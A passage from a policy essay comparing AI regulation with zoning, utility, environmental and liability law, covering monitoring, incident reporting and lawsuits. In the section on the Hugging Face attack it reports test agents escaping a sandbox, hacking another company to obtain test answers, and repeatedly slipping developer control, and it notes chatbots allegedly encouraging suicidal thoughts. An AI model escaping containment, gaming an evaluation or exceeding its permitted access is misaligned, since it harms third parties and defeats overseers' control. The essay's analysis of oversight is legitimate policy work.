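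Los Angeles announced its limit the same day, at a meeting of the school district's AI committee. The rule bars all pupils from using AI on district-owned devices this school year, while the district considers how to introduce the technology later (Education Week, 2026). The district can enforce this fairly easily because it controls the devices, but the rule doesn't cover pupils' own laptops at home, where they do much of their homework.

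City councils do something similar when they freeze construction while writing a new plan. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A freeze is easier to defend if it has an end date and officials use the time to write lasting rules.

Rules that regulate AI by use also depend on clear definitions. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported days before term began that it was still unclear which tools the New York moratorium covered. A school may not know that an update has added a chatbot to its reading software.

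### Who draws the zones

Zoning law usually gives residents a chance to comment before officials decide. The "Right to AI" proposed by Mushkani and colleagues, based on Henri Lefebvre's idea of a right to the city, would go further by letting people help decide what AI systems are for, what data they use and what risks are acceptable. It also goes beyond a right to have a decision explained or corrected.

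They adapt a "ladder" that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to rank forms of public participation, from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. Their version has four levels:

- People are only consumers, who may get to fill in a survey.
- Companies take some feedback but keep the decisions.
- Governments set the rules and may consult the public.
- Citizens hold much of the authority themselves.

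Participation would take place mainly through local AI councils, which would advise at first and might later gain the power to decide. Community data trusts would control how developers used local people's data and who benefited. Audits would be open to residents as well as experts, and panels of mediators would handle disputes. In fields such as medicine and aviation, Mushkani and colleagues would let the public set the goals and leave technical limits to specialists.

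Mushkani and colleagues examined nine existing projects. In one, called WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm sent more to organisations in poorer areas than human staff had. But Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that many of the nine projects shared knowledge more than power. They also warn that companies may invite participation for publicity, and they do not settle who would pay for participation.

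*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proposes something closer to a building code for the AI that cities use to assess and design public spaces. It argues that a city should commission this software as it commissions a street, then check it again at intervals. It proposes purchasing rules that cover updates, access for auditors and an end date. A city can impose these rules through its contracts without waiting for a new law, but they wouldn't cover software that private companies buy.

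Mushkani also tested participation in Montréal. Working with 30 community organisations, he collected 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces and used them to adjust an image generator. Residents then compared images from the adjusted and original models. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Mushkani takes the neutral answers as a sign of contested values, which he thinks officials should discuss and record instead of averaging. The neutral answers may also mean that the adjustment made little visible difference. In his smaller studies, residents agreed more about visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion narrowed some disagreements without ending them.

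Planning meetings give some reason for caution about AI councils. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts and reported in 2019 that the people who spoke were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners. The speakers also overwhelmingly opposed new housing. An AI council that met on weekday evenings could easily leave out warehouse workers on the late shift. Choosing members by lot and paying them would help make the council more representative.

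### What codes and zoning have achieved

Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in South Florida in 1992, although the area had one of the strictest building codes in the country. Investigators found that builders had often ignored the code and that inspectors had missed the violations. Florida responded with a statewide code, which took full effect in 2002.

Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done used insurance records from 2001 to 2010 to compare homes built before and after the change. They estimated in 2018 that the new code had cut windstorm losses by as much as 72% and saved about $6 in losses for every $1 it added to building costs. Codes can also protect neighbouring homes. Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower found that California homes built since 2008 were about 40% less likely to burn down in a wildfire than homes built in 1990 with the same exposure, and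 that the houses next door were slightly safer too.

Zoning has a worse record. It keeps some harmful uses away from homes, but it also limits how many homes people can build. Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks calculated in 2005 that flats in Manhattan sold for more than twice what it cost to add them to a new building, and blamed the gap on land use rules.

Auckland, New Zealand, tried the opposite policy in 2016, when it allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimated that this led to permits for nearly 22,000 extra homes over five years, about 4% of the existing stock. Relaxing the rules doesn't always work so quickly. When Chicago allowed larger buildings near some railway stations, Yonah Freemark found that land prices rose but permit applications did not increase over the next five years.

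Florida's code lets people build almost any house as long as it can withstand the wind, while zoning often stops them from building at all. The harm from zoning falls largely on people who would have moved in, and who don't attend the meetings. Rules on where people may use AI could also do harm that is hard to see. If an AI tutor would have helped some of New York's younger pupils, neither they nor their parents are likely to find out during the moratorium. Where a regulator can describe a safe installation, requiring one will probably do less harm than keeping AI out of a whole setting.

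### Borders, hidden systems and too few inspectors

Software, unlike a building, crosses borders easily, so an insurer can process its customers' claims on computers in another country. This is less of a problem for inspecting installations than for approving models. A building inspector can reject a badly built wall wherever the bricks came from, and a regulator could likewise hold an insurer responsible for how it handles local residents' claims, wherever its software runs.

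Zoning-style permits for AI work only if there is a local organisation to hold responsible, so they would not reach someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home. They are also harder to build into a general-purpose model than into a car. Waymo can program its cars to stay off freeways because they can detect whether they are on one, but a general-purpose model often can't distinguish a CV submitted by a recruiter who needs a permit from one submitted by a novelist inventing a character.

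Many AI systems are also invisible from outside. Neighbours notice an illegal extension, but rejected job applicants rarely know which software ranked them. Building violations can be hard to see too. After floods drowned people in basement flats in 2021, New York's mayor estimated that the city had at least 50,000 illegal ones.

Building law gives owners a reason to apply for permits, because work done without one can make a house harder to sell or insure. An AI law could create a similar incentive by making refusals unenforceable if they came from software without a permit. An insurer that used such software would then risk being unable to enforce its refusals.

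There would still be too few inspectors. The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If a fifth of them use AI, inspectors would have 1.2 million businesses to visit. An inspector who spends two days on each visit and works 220 days a year can make 110 visits, so visiting them all once a year would take almost 11,000 inspectors. If only one in 20 of those businesses used AI in ways that needed a permit, such as hiring or refusing claims, about 550 inspectors would be enough.

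Permit fees could pay for AI inspectors, as they pay for building inspectors in many cities. Governments could also let AI companies hire private inspectors, as Florida has let builders do since 2002. This adds capacity quickly, but the builder then chooses and pays the person who checks the work.

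## Monitoring: what each regime has to measure

An inspector who visits an insurer sees one installation on one day. That suits planning law, which controls particular sites, but the other regimes need different information. An approval regulator needs reports of products that failed after sale. A utility regulator needs records of outages, prices and refused customers, and an environmental regulator has to measure the condition of the whole shared environment. The table gives a non-AI example of each.

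| Regime and example | What it measures | Who collects it, and how often | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Makers report to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning of an event | A new warning, a recall or withdrawal |
| Public utility: electricity | Minutes without power per customer | Power companies report to regulators, usually once a year | An investigation, a fine or lower allowed income |
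| Environmental: ozone | The year's fourth-highest daily reading, averaged over three years | State agencies' monitors measure the air every hour | A stricter state plan |
| Planning and building: outer walls of tall buildings in New York City | A rating of safe, unsafe or in need of repair | The owner's inspector reports to the city every five years | Immediate protection for passers-by, then repairs |

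To calculate the electricity measure, a regulator multiplies the number of customers in each outage by the minutes it lasted, adds up the results for the year and divides by the total number of customers. If a company has 100,000 customers and 5,000 of them lose power for two hours, that outage adds six minutes to the average. The US Energy Information Administration put the American average for 2024 at about 11 hours, mostly because of hurricanes.

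### Waiting for somebody to report a failure

The FDA's system for monitoring medical devices works only if someone notices a failure and connects it to the device. If software misses the fracture in the warehouse worker's wrist, her clinic may see only an ordinary missed diagnosis. In a 2025 study, Boris Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's public database for problems with 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, nearly all about a few products. The other devices may have been safe, or their users may not have recognised the errors.

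The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale. But Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, point out that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to use it much more. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said that the agency cannot oversee AI on its own after it goes on sale.

Coleman and Pencina would focus monitoring on devices that give varying answers and could seriously hurt patients. If a device keeps learning from new data, its maker would repeat the original tests, less often as long as the results stayed stable. If the variation comes from the way the software works, hospitals' record systems would log its errors, including harmless ones. Repeating the original tests is cheap, but it won't show whether a device has become less accurate because the patients have changed. To detect that, hospitals would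 have to add recent cases, which the proposal allows.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the deadlines. A provider normally has 15 days after learning of an incident, but 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is irreversibly disrupted or a serious incident harms people's shared interests across several countries. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause. The seller of a hiring tool might struggle to give that notice if another company makes the underlying model and replaces it overnight.

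Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The guidance defines the last category narrowly so that authorities don't receive reports they can't act on. A hiring tool that excludes applicants by ethnicity would count, but a few mistaken rejections would not. For medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, since device law already requires makers to report injuries.

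Providers will probably not have to report under these rules before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules start. They will also have to keep a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the 2026 amendments let them write this plan without the Commission's template. That saves companies work but may make their records harder to combine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

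The first big test of the reporting rules for the most powerful models came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

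California already had a reporting law, SB 53. Its text, which CounselStack reproduces, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report need only contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

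But an official from that office told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had explained why this might happen. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack seemed to meet parts of this definition but not clearly all.

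Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until someone investigates. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That concern is fair if each report takes weeks of work, but California's form requires very little.

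New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. IRMI, which publishes information on risk and insurance, adds that large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a shorter deadline would not have led to a report of the Hugging Face attack.

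The EU's separate duty for the makers of the most powerful models produced more. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company did not formally report two other incidents, in which its agents targeted a software registry called RubyGems and used a German website as a message board. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers had made the RubyGems incident public.

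Euractiv adds that the AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that similar future incidents may fall outside the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them.

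OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law relies on companies to disclose what they know and on officials to check it. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

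Outsiders can check only what they can see. Researchers from the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where the public can also report incidents, which would help a victim such as Hugging Face more than someone whose insurer quietly refuses her claim.

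### Outages, prices and dependence

A utility regulator for AI could start with information that companies already publish. Large developers list their prices and post notices when their services fail, but they choose what to post, and none has to calculate the average number of minutes lost per customer. That average would also count a minute lost by a hospital the same as a minute lost by a hobbyist. No agency collects records of customers that AI companies turn away. The public learned that Windsurf had lost access to Claude because Windsurf complained and the press reported it.

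The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank to notify its supervisor within four hours of deciding that a technology failure is major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The bank must then send a fuller report within three days. Banks also keep registers of their technology contracts, and supervisors used these registers to choose the critical suppliers they now oversee.

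A similar register for AI might be more useful than any outage figure. It could show, for example, that 30 insurers rely on one model, including those that use it through a cloud company or another firm's software. A regulator would then know whom to warn when the model changed, and which insurers' records to compare.

### People missing from the data

An environmental regulator would need measurements from everyone affected, including people who don't use AI. Public databases provide only a small part of this. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built mainly from news stories, added 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford's AI Index. The increase could reflect more harm from AI or more press attention to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that also draws on the news, and the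 European Commission wants its own reporting to be compatible with it. A routine claim that was wrongly refused will rarely appear in either the database or the monitor.

AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish data on how people use products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In September 2025, OpenAI staff and outside economists released a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Software sorted the messages by subject so the researchers did not have to read them. More than 70% of recent messages were unrelated to work. The study left out business accounts, which an insurer might use. Even if it had included them, records of what an insurer asked would not show whether its decisions were right.

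Parikh and colleagues object to relying on data that covers only a company's active users. They compare this to studying the effects of smoking by looking only at people who buy cigarettes. Without data on non-users, researchers cannot tell what share of the population uses AI or compare users with everyone else.

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,163 American adults for the Brookings Institution in 2025. It found that 17% used AI for health purposes, such as checking symptoms or tracking fitness, including 30% of Black adults, 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults. About a fifth of college-educated adults used AI every day, compared with 8% of other adults. A company could not have worked out these rates from its own users' messages alone.

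The survey is too small to give precise results for small groups. Even with a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for all 1,163 respondents, but about eight or nine for the 112 who were not Black, white or Hispanic. Parikh and colleagues treat the results for racial groups as suggestive. They also know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health, so researchers can describe who uses AI but not how it affects their health.

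People also cannot report software they have never seen, such as the program that sorted the warehouse worker's claim. Researchers would need records from insurers, employers and hospitals to measure ambient exposure.

Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data with independent researchers and accept audits. They also propose registries of AI exposure, modelled on the networks that track drug side effects. Drug regulators can demand such information, but AI companies control most of the data about their own products. With better access, researchers could also learn from sudden changes, for example by comparing users' health before and after the date a company altered its safety filters.

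### Detecting a small rise in wrong refusals

Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses 1.0% of claims, and an update raises that to 1.2%. Across 10 million claims, that is 20,000 more wrong refusals. To detect the rise, somebody has to recheck samples of claims from before and after the update.

Statisticians usually design such a comparison to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and to detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. The number of claims needed in each period is then:

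n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.010 and 0.012. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The required sample is about 43,000 claims in each period.

The number is large because the count of wrong refusals varies by chance. In 43,000 claims from each period, reviewers would expect to find about 430 wrong refusals before the update and 516 after it, a difference of 86. Even if the update had changed nothing, the counts would typically differ by about 30. With 4,300 claims from each period, the expected difference would be less than nine, smaller than the typical chance difference of about ten.

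If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to recheck a claim, rechecking 43,000 claims would take eight people a year, and the regulator needs that many rechecked in each period. Few insurers would pay for this, and many employers and hospitals don't make 43,000 comparable decisions in a year. If 50 insurers shared the work, each would recheck 860 claims per period. An insurer relying only on its own 860 claims would reliably detect an increase in the error rate only if the rate nearly tripled.

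American state insurance examiners already inspect claims, much as a planning authority might, but for a different purpose. They usually sample files, often about a hundred, and treat an error rate above 7% as a sign of a general problem. That can catch an insurer that routinely mishandles claims, but at an error rate of 1.2%, an examiner would expect to find about one mistake in a hundred files, well below that threshold.

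Pooling can hide a problem at a single insurer. If one insurer's error rate rises from 1% to 3% while 49 others stay the same, the combined rate rises only to 1.04%. The regulator should therefore pool the records of insurers that use the same version of a model in similar ways, and still inspect individual insurers. It should also expect false alarms. If it compares 100 systems every month, about five will appear to have changed by chance, so it should investigate an alarm before any recall.

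When only the model changes, the insurer could reduce the reviewing by running the old and new versions on the same 43,000 claims and having reviewers check only the claims on which the two versions disagree. If that were 3% of the claims, reviewers would have 1,290 files to read. The model's maker would have to keep the old version available for a while, and the test would miss errors that come from the insurer's clerks or from a change in the kinds of claims people make.

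### Sharing numbers instead of files

A regulator can pool insurers' error rates without collecting claim files, which even for a broken wrist contain a name, a medical history and often details of the person's job. Each insurer can send just the number of claims its reviewers checked and the number of refusals they found to be wrong.

The FDA's Sentinel system already studies drugs this way. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records, run the FDA's queries on their own computers and send back summaries. Coleman and Pencina want to build on it with a registry shared by hospitals that use the same AI device. Software at each hospital would turn patients' records into anonymous totals, and the registry would alert the FDA, the maker and the hospitals if the totals looked wrong. Makers would not see patients' records, and hospitals would not see makers' code. Hospitals and makers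 would take part voluntarily, so those with the worst results might stay out.

Insurers may also want to hide their totals from competitors and from the regulator. Suppose one insurer finds 8 wrong refusals and another finds 11. They agree on a secret random number, say 500, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first reports 508 and the second −489, and the regulator adds these to get the total of 19 without learning either insurer's result. Dozens of insurers can do the same in pairs. But the regulator cannot tell which insurer to inspect, so the rules might require insurers to reveal their own figures if the total gets too high.

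Small totals can identify people. If a report showed that an insurer had wrongly refused its only claim from a wheelchair user in a small town, her neighbours could guess who she was. Statistical agencies often withhold such figures or add a little random error to them. An error of about ten would barely matter in a combined total of 430 wrong refusals, but it would make one insurer's total of nine meaningless. It is therefore better to combine the insurers' figures before adding the error.

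Some harms can't be found from totals. To count the applicants whom every employer rejects, someone has to link each applicant's records across employers. A trusted body could replace names with codes and let researchers work only on its own computers, but it would still hold a list of every job each person had failed to get. An age, a postcode and a work history can also identify someone without a name. Before creating such a list, a regulator should have evidence that the harm is serious, perhaps from a small study with volunteers.

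Checks for discrimination need sensitive data too. Paul Weiss explains that the EU's 2026 amendments let deployers use data on characteristics such as ethnicity and health to find and correct bias, if no other data would do. Other organisations must not have access to that data. An employer could therefore check its own rejections, but several employers could not simply combine their files to look for a pattern too small for any of them to detect alone.

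Protecting AI companies' secrets raises a different problem, because the public may need to know what happened in an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Instead, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary that leaves out trade secrets. The office's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary. New York's summaries start a year later. Only a few companies make the most powerful models, so a summary of one or two incidents will either let readers guess the company or contain very little.

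Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need confidentiality, and suggest that a company could send a short notice at first and the details once it had dealt with the incident. But they want officials to share more of the information with governments that can act on it, and with the public where possible. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions because they could read OpenAI's account.

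Aviation separates learning about mistakes from punishing them. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA cannot fine pilots, whereas the EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents and can fine the companies that send them.

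## Liability: who pays under each regime

Governments keep the fines they collect. If a regulator fines an insurer for wrongly refusing claims, the policyholders get none of the money, so they usually have to sue. What they must prove, and whom they can sue, depends on which body of law they sue under.

### Carelessness and defects

Most injury claims are for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm for which courts award money. Under strict product liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the defendant supplied a defective product and that the defect caused her harm. If a defective bottle of lemonade explodes in her hand, the maker pays even if it ran its factory well.

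The exploding bottle is a bad copy of a sound design, but a fault in an AI model is usually in every copy, so the claimant has to prove that the design is defective. American courts mostly ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a different design would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But few people have settled expectations of a chatbot. The second test brings back much of the argument over whether the company's choices were reasonable, which strict liability was meant to avoid, and a family cannot retrain a model to show that another version would have answered differently.

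Cause is even harder to prove. Suppose the clinic's software, which runs on another company's general-purpose model, misses the fracture in the warehouse worker's wrist, and the wrist heals badly. The model may have erred, the software company may have given it poor instructions, the clinic may have fed it a blurred scan, or a doctor may have trusted the result too quickly. Each party can blame the others, and each holds part of the evidence. By the time of the trial, the model's maker may have replaced it, so that nobody can reproduce the error.

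Liability is harder to assign when the companies involved are in different countries. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. An injured patient can sue the local company, but the law has not settled whether the American developer owes anything.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products first put on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except free open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

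The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once the worker shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, while protecting its trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

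She does not have to work out whether the model or the software around it went wrong. The software company is liable for any defective component it built in, and so is the component's maker. A model reached over the internet probably counts as a component, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs in order to work. She can collect the full amount from either company, even if the clinic also made a mistake, and no contract can take that right away. The companies can then sue each other, although a small software firm may get its customers to waive that right in advance.

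The directive also deals with updates better than most product law. A company can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the company's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. AI companies may benefit more from another defence, under which a maker is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company might argue this about a fault hidden among a model's billions of parameters. Countries may restrict that defence for particular kinds of product.

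The directive's biggest gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and the loss of private property or data, but not purely financial loss. The worker could therefore sue under it over the missed fracture but not over the refused claim, and a rejected job applicant would have no case under it. Both would have to rely on other national laws for those claims, without the new presumptions. A clinic or insurer that only uses someone else's software is not liable under the directive, but one that builds its own counts as a manufacturer.

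### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have no such definition. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that users had a constitutional right to receive its output as speech.

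In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, so she held that the app was a product only where the claims concerned its design rather than its content. The design choices at issue included the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms of the app's characters. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed the claim that Google had supplied a component. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

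*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it tells people. The post also warns that companies could become strictly liable for any service built on their models, which might lead them to stop selling access and leave fewer competitors. The first objection is strong. The second goes further than the ruling, which relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to this particular app and played a substantial part in integrating it. Conway said that merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough.

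No higher court reviewed her reasoning. The case settled along with others in four states, according to *The Warning Label* by the newsletter writer scenarica. Another verdict suggests that claimants may not need product law. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, although the court had refused to extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The next test may be a group of twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. According to the National Law Review, the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Legislators could also decide the question. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes one such proposal.

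State attorneys general have sued OpenAI under several legal theories. Florida's suit against the company and Sam Altman, filed in June 2026, has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability for a defective design and a failure to warn (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued in October, mainly under consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026), soon after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

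The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That charge is easier to prove than the cause of a death, because the state can compare what the company told the public with what it knew. But such suits punish misleading statements more directly than dangerous products, so a company could lower its risk of being sued by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

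Negligence claims raise a different problem when the victim never used the chatbot. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Damage to reputation falls under a separate branch of law, defamation. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit over its AI's statements about the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

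### What a blackout costs the power company

On 13 July 1977 a failure in Consolidated Edison's network blacked out most of New York City. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant in Queens, had no running water because his building's pump needed electricity. He went to fetch some from the basement, fell on the dark stairs and was injured. He sued his landlord and Con Edison. In another case, a jury had already found that the company's gross negligence caused the blackout.

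In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that Con Edison owed Strauss no duty on the shared stairs of his building, because he bought electricity only for his flat and the landlord bought it for the shared areas. The judges used the contract to limit the company's duty so that liability would stay manageable when one failure affected millions of people. Judge Bernard Meyer dissented, arguing that the company had not shown that the claims would ruin it.

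Customers' claims for outages are also limited. Con Edison's tariff excused it from paying for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence, and many utilities have similar terms. Regulators approve the tariff along with the price, which would be higher if the company had to cover all the spoiled food and missed shifts. Customers therefore get cheaper power but bear most of their own losses, and those with a lot to lose buy generators or insurance. In return for limited liability, the utility accepts price control and a duty to serve.

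AI companies often get similar protection without those duties, through contracts that cap damages at about what the customer paid in the previous year. An insurer that pays $200,000 a year for a model might get a refund of about $1,100 for a two-day outage. The warehouse worker signed no such contract, so the cap does not bind her, but a rule like the one in *Strauss* would still defeat her claim.

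Lawmakers who offered AI companies this bargain would have to define a failure of service. Con Edison's tariff covered "irregular or defective" supply as well as interruptions, and an AI company could call a wrong answer defective supply. The case for limiting liability is much stronger for outages, because customers can arrange a backup, whereas people harmed by a wrong answer could not have protected themselves.

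### Paying to clean up

The US Superfund law of 1980 takes nearly the opposite approach. The government can charge the cost of cleaning up a toxic site to its current owner, whoever owned it when the dumping took place, companies that sent waste there and some of those who transported it. The government doesn't have to prove carelessness, and these parties can be liable even if the dumping was legal at the time. Each can be liable for the whole bill unless it shows a reasonable way to divide the harm, so officials don't have to trace each leak to one company's barrels.

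The AI equivalent of a clean-up would be to reopen old decisions. In the earlier example, a software update added 20,000 wrong refusals among 10 million claims. If insurers refused a tenth of those claims, someone would have to recheck a million files to find the mistakes, which would cost $15 million at 20 minutes a file and $45 an hour. Few customers would sue over a small claim, but a regulator could order the review and make the insurers, the software company and the model's maker jointly liable for the cost.

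Superfund also shows that broad liability can be expensive to run. Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the research organisation RAND reported in 1992 that 88% of what insurers had spent on Superfund claims went on transaction costs, mostly legal ones. Under joint liability, the injured person does not have to prove which defendant caused which part of the harm, but the defendants then dispute this among themselves.

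Public nuisance, an older environmental claim, covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as clean air or an open road. A court can order the defendant to end the interference and pay to repair the harm. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

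Nuisance law fits the facts of this case better than product liability does, because the models were experimental and their agents harmed a company that was not using them. It is much less certain that nuisance also covers the sale of lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids. California's courts have been more receptive. In January 2026 an appeals court there let stand, for now, a ruling that allowed such a claim against PepsiCo, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo Inc*. The Chamber, which represents business, had urged the court to intervene. If nuisance grows to cover anything that contributes to a social problem, companies will find it hard to know in advance what they must avoid.

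In the United States, the Clean Water Act also lets people affected by pollution sue a company for breaking its permit, after giving 60 days' notice. They can win a court order and their legal costs, but any penalty goes to the government. The permit sets numerical limits and the company must publish its discharges, so a fishing club can often prove its case from the company's own reports. Similar suits over AI would do little until regulators had set limits and made companies publish the figures needed to check them.

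### Breaking the code and keeping to it

Building law gives claimants a simpler way to prove carelessness. If a tenant falls on stairs that lack the handrail the code requires, courts in many American states treat the breach as carelessness, provided the code was meant to prevent that kind of accident. In other states the breach is only evidence for the jury to weigh. Either way, the tenant must prove that the missing handrail caused the fall.

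An AI permit could work in the same way. Suppose an insurer's permit allows its software to sort claims under $5,000, and the software refuses one for $20,000. The customer could point to the permit and show that the unauthorised use cost her money, without needing an expert to explain the model. The dispute would then be about the deployer's conduct, which is easier to see than the inside of the model.

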